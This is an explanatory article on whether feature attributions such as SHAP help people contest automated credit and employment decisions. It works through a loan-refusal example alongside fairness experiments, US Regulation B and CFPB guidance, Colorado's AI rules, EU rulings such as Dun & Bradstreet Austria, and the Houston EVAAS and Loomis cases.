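| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30 to 10 percent | 28.5 |
| Rejected applicants can get a human review | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| The system gives a "meaningful explanation" | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

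When mistakes were more common, the value job seekers placed on an appeal changed by less than five percentage points, the limit the researchers had set in advance for a negligible change. Explanations showed the same pattern. If job seekers wanted appeals only to correct mistakes, they should have valued them more as mistakes increased, so Wang and colleagues infer that people may value such procedures partly for their own sake.

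This makes the Dublin result harder to interpret. If people appeal partly because they want someone to treat them properly, an explanation that feels respectful could satisfy that wish without giving them any information about their case. The hiring experiment can't show whether this happens, because participants knew only how often each system failed and had no rejection of their own to appeal.

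### Perceived fairness

Many experiments instead measure whether people think a decision was fair. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Yurrita, Draws and colleagues gave 267 people high- or low-stakes loan approval scenarios. They varied whether the decision came with an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest it. Explanations improved people's view of the information they had received, and the chance to contest improved their view of the procedure. Both views contributed to how fair the decision seemed overall. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight made a difference.

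According to VanNostrand and colleagues, the explanations in that study were text that combined feature importance with counterfactuals, so the effect can't be credited to attributions alone. Wang and colleagues note that the study kept the system's performance fixed. It therefore shows that explanations make a loan decision seem fairer, but not whether they would do the same for a wrong decision.

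Experiments on AI judges make that possibility more worrying. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people consider human judges fairer than AI judges, but that making decisions more interpretable narrows the gap. People seemed to prefer human judges mainly because they expected more accurate outcomes and more thorough consideration, rather than because they doubted an AI judge would let them speak. An explanation that raised those expectations without making the AI judge more accurate would also make the judge's mistakes seem fairer.

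In *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Yurrita (2023) argues that researchers should study how explanations affect perceived fairness in relation to the right to contest, instead of treating explanations as ends in themselves. That would be an improvement, because someone who has spotted a mistake needs something different from the lender than someone who feels fairly treated.

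The effect on perceived fairness may also be smaller outside the laboratory, where a refused applicant usually gets one letter in one style. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues found in three experiments that the style of an explanation affected people's sense of justice mainly when they saw several styles. When people saw the same style repeatedly, differences between the scenarios obscured any effect of style.

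### From imagined refusals to real ones

Saying that one would appeal is easier than appealing, which takes time and requires knowing that an appeal is possible. *Designing for Contestation* describes a survey by Myers West of people whose posts online platforms had removed. Of those surveyed, 230 had appealed and 245 had not. Some of the people who had not appealed said they didn't know how or expected no reply. An average of 5.26 on a seven-point scale would suggest a much greater readiness to appeal, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the two groups faced different decisions.

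The difference between people with and without explanations could carry over to real situations better than the average does, since both groups imagine the same thing. But there is reason to doubt this too, because participants in an experiment read the explanation at the researchers' request. In the interviews about holiday rentals, some people admitted that they would otherwise have ignored the information sheet, so it would not have informed or reassured them.

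Imagined scenarios could also understate how useful explanations are. A person who has really lost a court case can compare the court's reasons with what they remember, but a person who only imagines losing has no such memories. An experiment can give participants an invented history, as the proposed loan experiment does, but they may not defend an invented payment record as stubbornly as their own.

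A lender could avoid most of these problems by running the test on its own applicants. It could randomly assign refused applicants to receive attributions, a copy of their file, or a tool for exploring how their score would change, then record who appeals and who wins. Someone independent would also have to check the files of a random sample of people who didn't appeal, and ask them whether any late payments listed were really theirs, because counting successful appeals would miss people whom an explanation had wrongly reassured.

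## What laws and courts require an explanation to contain

No law obliges a lender to run that experiment, but since the 1970s American law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, and European law now gives people a right to an explanation of many automated decisions. None of these rules mentions SHAP or any other attribution method. A lender could comply with some of them by providing a list of feature contributions, but that list may still be of little use to the person who receives it.

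### Principal reasons for refusing credit

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, an American lender generally has 30 days to tell an applicant that it has refused her credit. It must also give the specific, principal reasons for the refusal, or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough, so the loan applicant's lender could not simply write that she scored 0.29 and needed 0.38.

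The official commentary on Regulation B requires a lender's stated reasons to describe accurately the factors it "actually considered or scored". The lender must disclose a principal reason even if the applicant would find it puzzling, but it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

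Attributions suit these requirements well. A lender with a complicated model can turn them into a notice in four steps:

1. Choose a reference and calculate each feature's contribution to the applicant's score.
2. Discard the features that raised her score compared with the reference.
3. Rank the rest by size, combining closely related features into one reason.
4. Translate the top few into standard phrases.

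The numbers disappear at the last step, and the regulation doesn't require the lender to disclose them.

The commentary suggests two reference points for selecting reasons from a credit scoring system. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. The lender may also use any other method that produces substantially similar results.

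This advice assumes a scorecard that gives each factor its own points. In the loan formula, income and credit history share the term 0.4ab, so neither has its own points until an attribution method divides that term. A lender that uses Shapley values would have to rely on the allowance for methods that produce similar results. But a model with many interactions has no scorecard results to compare the Shapley values with, so it would be hard to show whether the two are similar.

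### Two notices for one refusal

The table turns the lender's first two accounts of the refusal into notices, using phrases from Regulation B's sample form.

| Position | Compared with the first approved applicant | Compared with the second approved applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income insufficient for amount of credit requested | Limited credit experience |
| 2 | Delinquent past or present credit obligations with others | Delinquent past or present credit obligations with others |
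| 3 | Limited credit experience | (No third reason) |

Neither notice follows the commentary exactly, because each compares her with one person instead of an average, and those two people scored 0.58 and 0.51, well above the threshold of 0.38. But the lender could produce both notices using the methods the commentary accepts.

Suppose that everyone who only just passed has an income of 0.5, a credit history of 0.5 and late payments of 0.3, which gives a score of 0.39. Compared with them, the applicant's credit history contributes −0.06, her late payments −0.04 and her income nothing. This comparison produces the notice that leaves out income. If applicants as a whole have the same values as the first approved applicant, comparing the rejected applicant with them puts income at the top. The lender could probably defend either notice as lawful, but her idea of why she failed would depend on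 which one she received.

The commentary does make it harder for the lender to use the third approved applicant as the reference. That applicant's late payments were also 0.5, so the comparison removed late payments from her explanation. Both accepted methods count late payments against her in this example, so a notice that omitted them would not be substantially similar to the result of either. The rule leaves the lender some choice of reference, but doesn't let it choose a person just because the comparison hides an awkward reason.

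Both notices would help this applicant. She has never paid a bill late, so the word "delinquent" should alarm her even without a number. Someone who had paid late twice, but whose file listed five late payments, would find nothing to dispute in the same phrase.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act fills part of this gap. If the lender used a report from a credit bureau, its notice must name the bureau and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors in it. The bureau generally has 30 days to investigate a dispute. She could find the stranger's payments in the report whatever the lender's attribution showed. But neither statute requires the lender to reconsider its decision after the bureau corrects the record. She may have to apply again, as if she were seeking recourse, even though the lender's own rule, applied to a correct record, would have entitled her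 to the loan the first time.

### What the American regulator withdrew

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, once told lenders in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that they must give specific reasons however complicated their algorithms are. It said lenders could not be excused because their technology was too opaque to yield accurate reasons. In a footnote, it warned that methods for calculating explanations after the fact approximate the model, and that a lender must be able to check the approximation.

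Under the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023), a lender couldn't tick the closest reason on the sample form if it didn't accurately and specifically describe why the lender had refused someone. This matters for a model with hundreds of unusual features. If a model lowered an applicant's score because of her occupation, the closest reason on the form might be "insufficient income", which could lead her to look for the wrong mistake.

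The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, as the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records. The Act, Regulation B and the commentary did not change, so lenders must still give accurate principal reasons, and a court could reach the circulars' conclusions from the regulation's own words. But current guidance no longer contains a clear warning that lenders must validate their attributions. An applicant who thinks her notice rests on a poor approximation has also lost a document she could have quoted.

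On the same day, the bureau withdrew a 2021 opinion that matching records to people by name alone in credit files falls short of the accuracy the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires. A debt adviser who suspected that a lender or credit bureau was mixing up clients with common surnames would have found that opinion more useful than any feature attribution, though she could still argue the point from the statute.

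### Colorado's right to see and correct the data

Colorado will require more than federal law does from 1 January 2027. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), banks will have to clearly disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show people all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct mistakes.

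For the loan applicant, seeing the data is better than seeing a list of contributions. She would see late payments recorded as 0.5 and could correct the entry, whichever reference the lender had used. Attributions would be more useful to someone whose lender used hundreds of features. Seeing the data would be little help to a person who accepted every entry but objected to the lender's use of credit history.

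The state has also adopted detailed rules. *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the rules extend to decisions about existing loans and set out when a company may decline a request for human review. Even with exceptions, a right to human review gives a refused borrower more than Regulation B does, though its value will depend on how often companies can use the exceptions.

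While the rules were in draft, Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student at the University of North Texas, asked the state to require reasons specific to each decision. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* (2026) summarises the comment and illustrates it with a job application. An applicant who learns only that an employer considered "employment information" doesn't know what to investigate. If she learns that her file shows four months of relevant experience and the employer wanted twelve, she can dispute the record, the standard or how the employer applied it.

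An attribution falls between those two statements. It would show that experience lowered her score, and perhaps by how much, but it wouldn't give the four months or the twelve. A lender can easily add the recorded value. Supplying the standard is harder, because a model with interactions between features has no fixed requirement for each one. For example, the lender would accept an income of 0.74 from the loan applicant, but would accept a lower income from someone with a longer credit history.

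### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. A company may make them if, for example, a contract requires it or the person consents. The company must then let her obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. The regulation separately entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

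Often one company calculates a credit score and another uses it to make a decision. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the score itself can count as the automated decision. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that this happens when the other company "draws strongly" on the score. The company that calculates the score is therefore not exempt from these duties just because another company makes the final decision.

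In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what the information must contain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet to refuse a €10-a-month contract to a woman the judgment calls CK. She asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had assessed her, and Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to tell her. The company appealed, citing trade secrecy.

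An Austrian court ruled against the company in 2019. The company had given CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. The court considered this too little for her to understand how the score came about. CK then had to go to court again to enforce the ruling, because the City of Vienna decided that the company had already done enough.

The information she had received also seemed to be wrong. It showed her as having very good credit, although the assessment that reached the phone operator had led it to treat her as unable to afford ten euros a month. The second Austrian court appointed an expert, who thought that Dun & Bradstreet should disclose at least:

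- the personal data it had used
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had given CK on each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

To let CK check this information, the expert would also have required a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Austrian court asked the Court of Justice whether European law required such disclosures. One item it asked about was "the influence of these parameters and input variables on the calculated rating", which is close to a description of feature attribution.

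Without going through the items one by one, the Court of Justice held that a person has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It linked this right to the right to contest a decision, which does not fully protect people who cannot first understand the reasons for the decision.

A complex formula alone does not meet the standard, and neither does a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Austrian court could, however, find it sufficient to tell CK how far different data would have led to a different result. Such an explanation is closer to a counterfactual or a what-if query than to an attribution.

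### Whether a list of contributions would pass

The judgment does not require or exclude attributions. A short list of contributions is more concise than a formula, and it shows the applicant something about how the company used her data. But there are good reasons to doubt that the list alone would be enough.

The explanation must let her understand which of her personal data the company used. In the comparison with the second approved applicant, income contributes nothing because both people earn the same. The formula still uses her income, which together with credit history accounts for 0.19 of her score. If the lender left out every feature that contributed zero, as a short notice usually would, she could wrongly conclude that it had ignored her income. A complete list of the data would prevent this.

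A list without a reference or a threshold also describes little of the procedure. If the applicant reads "late payments, −0.08", she can't tell that the lender compared her with one approved person or that it refuses everyone below 0.38. Similarly, the statement CK received about equal weighting described the importance of some factors but gave her no way to connect them to the result.

The method the Court of Justice suggested would suit the loan applicant better only if the lender varied her late payments as well as her income. The judgment doesn't settle who chooses what to vary.

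European law gives her another way to discover the stranger's payments, because she has a separate right to a copy of her data and to have mistakes corrected. The Court of Justice treated checking whether the data are accurate as part of the general right of access, and understanding how the company used them as part of the right to an explanation.

Trade secrecy does not automatically defeat either right. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when a trade secret was at stake, and the judgment rules that out. Such a procedure would have made things much easier for Glenn Rodríguez, who had to compare his COMPAS results with those of other prisoners because the weights were secret.

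The applicant might still be unable to check the explanation herself. She is entitled to an explanation of the procedure the company actually applied, but a false explanation can look as clear as a true one. If the evidence that would show it is false contains other people's scores, she may have to rely on an authority or a judge to examine it. *ExpProof*, the scheme that lets applicants verify a LIME explanation without seeing the model, could help her check the calculation, but not the lender's choice of settings.

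### New European rights for borrowers

The data protection regulation's right to contest applies only to solely automated decisions, so a lender could try to avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, makes this harder. It covers most unsecured consumer loans up to €100,000, and its protections apply whenever assessing a borrower "involves" automated processing of personal data.

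According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a borrower can then demand human intervention from the lender and a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic, its risks and its effects on the decision. She can also give her point of view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. In France, according to La Pause Info's *Crédit refusé après une analyse automatisée* (2026), the aim is for a person to look at the file again instead of sending back the same result, though the lender can still refuse.

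A list of contributions could form part of this explanation, but they add up to a difference between scores, and the directive also requires the lender to explain the effect on the decision. The lender would at least have to add that 0.29 was too low and 0.38 would have been enough. The right to a review matters more to the loan applicant. With an American notice, she might discover the stranger's payments but then have to apply again, whereas a European lender must review the original refusal if she asks.

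The directive doesn't specify which objections the reviewer must accept. If the reviewer corrected the applicant's file, the lender's own rule would require approving the loan. But the reviewer could read her rent records and still refuse her, and it is unclear on what grounds she could complain.

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives a further right to people adversely affected by decisions involving "high-risk" uses of AI, such as credit scoring. They can ask for an explanation of the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". This wording suggests an account of the whole decision, including what the humans did, more than a list of inputs.

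The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that define and regulate high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 depends on that definition, so it would have little practical effect until the postponed rules applied. The delay would make little difference to most borrowers, because Article 86 applies only where other European law doesn't already provide the same right.

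### Finding out who refused the loan

A borrower can use these rights only if she knows which company to ask. In October 2026, Italy's data protection authority decided two cases that arose from one refused loan. An employee of Poste Italiane, the Italian postal company, had applied through her employer's portal for a loan from Deutsche Bank. She complained that when the bank refused her, it entered her existing debts and net income on a platform that other Poste staff could see.

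The authority fined Poste €48,000. Rijo (2026), in *Italy fines Poste Italiane €48,000 over BancoPosta loan privacy notice*, reports that the privacy notice for applicants did not explain that their data went to Deutsche Bank, which made the lending decision. Poste argued that it had kept the notice short to avoid "privacy fatigue", but the authority rejected this defence. The Court of Justice has asked for a concise explanation, but even a short notice has to contain what the reader needs.

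Contestability's *Before a refused applicant can contest the grounds, she has to know* (2026) adds that the bank was fined €33,000. According to the bank, applicants heard only the final outcome, through Poste, and saw none of the analysis of their finances. The bank could use a notes field to tell Poste why it had refused someone, so that Poste could explain.

The authority didn't find that the refusal was automated or rule on whether the bank's reasons were adequate, so the cases are not evidence about what an explanation of a model must contain. They show a more basic obstacle, since even a perfect attribution in Deutsche Bank's files would not have helped an applicant who thought that Poste had refused her.

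### Scores that nobody could recalculate

A school district in Houston, Texas, evaluated teachers partly with EVAAS, a statistical program from the company SAS that estimates how much each teacher contributes to students' progress in tests. Teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. SAS treated the program as a trade secret, so teachers couldn't check their scores, and their union sued.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court considered whether this violated the teachers' right to due process, which the US Constitution guarantees before a public body takes away certain jobs. The teachers received their scores and some general information about the method. Even their expert, whom a court order gave much more access, could not reproduce the scores.

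The judge pointed out that a score might be wrong because of a mistake in the data or the computer code. The district had no practical way to correct a single teacher's score. It said that doing so would mean running the whole analysis again, which would cost money and could change everyone else's score. The judge refused to dismiss the due process claim before trial, though he rejected the teachers' other constitutional claims. He also suggested that the district could respect the trade secret by no longer using the scores for such decisions.

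The two sides settled later that year without a trial. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on these scores while the scores remained unverifiable, and paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs. The teachers won most of what they wanted, but the case is less of a precedent than it would have been with a final judgment.

A list of contributions would probably not have satisfied this judge. It might have helped a teacher notice that the program had counted students she never taught, just as the loan applicant could notice late payments that weren't hers. But the judge was also concerned about errors in the calculation itself. An attribution calculated from a faulty program would divide up the wrong score without revealing the error, so someone would have to recalculate the score independently to find it.

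The Wisconsin Supreme Court had required less in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis objected when a judge used his COMPAS score in sentencing, because he couldn't see how the program had weighted his answers. The court allowed the score, with written warnings about its limits. It reasoned in part that Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into the score, and that the sentence did not depend on the score alone.

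Those two cases treat access to the inputs very differently. The Wisconsin standard would be almost enough for the loan applicant's complaint, since her inputs contain the error. It would have helped Rodríguez less, because he could already see his answers but not how much each one mattered. Neither case would help the loan applicant directly, because constitutional due process binds public bodies and her lender is a private company.

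### Whether a legal explanation must be faithful to the model

The Houston judge wanted to know whether the scores were right. Scholars disagree about whether a legally required explanation has to describe what the model actually did or can just give acceptable reasons for the decision.

Babic and Cohen, who called explanations after the fact "fool's gold", favor faithfulness. They object that when a simple second model imitates the real one, its reasons are not the ones that produced the decision, however plausible they sound. This objection applies well to LIME but less well to exact Shapley values, which divide the real model's output without fitting an imitation. The legal texts mostly support Babic and Cohen. Regulation B's commentary refers to factors "actually considered or scored", and the Court of Justice refers to principles "actually applied".

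The opposing argument is that it would be strange to demand a complete account of a model's workings when nobody could give one of an official's brain. Courts usually judge an American government agency by the grounds it stated, and seldom ask what its officials were privately thinking. A decision can be lawful if those grounds support it. Kolarova and Schmude's case for giving people justifications is similarly appealing, because someone who disputes a policy needs the reasons for it more than a list of scores.

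The comparison with people is weaker in lending. When an American loan officer decides by judgment instead of a scoring system, Regulation B's commentary still requires the reasons to relate to what that officer actually reviewed. A refused applicant also has a practical need for the true reason. If the lender gave an acceptable reason, such as her short credit history, when it had actually refused her over late payments, she would send rent records and never discover that the late payments were on a stranger's debts.

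Thornhill's comment to Colorado offers a way to separate the two demands by distinguishing what produced a score from why the institution acted on it. The lender's explanation of why the applicant scored 0.29 should be faithful to the formula. Its explanation of why it refuses people below 0.38 concerns its risk policy, and no attribution method can provide that. An applicant may need both explanations, and would be unable to make some objections if the lender gave only one.

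Some critics think technical methods can't deliver what the law promises. SmarterArticles reports that a legal scholar in Poland calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", and that a systematic review found that most research meant to connect law with explainable AI fails to do so. These are good reasons not to assume that a lender complies with the law just because it has run SHAP. But some technical answers could still help, such as the result of running the model without the late payments.

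Requiring faithfulness also wouldn't determine which of the two notices the lender should send. Both come from correct calculations with the real formula, and they differ only because the lender compared the applicant with different people. Of the rules described here, only Regulation B's commentary addresses whom to compare her with, and it allows two groups that can produce different reasons. A regulator could fix this by choosing one group, or by requiring every notice to include the applicant's recorded values and the result of changing each one. With the second option, she would learn that the lender had recorded her late payments as 0.5 and would have approved her at 0.05, whichever reason the notice listed first.
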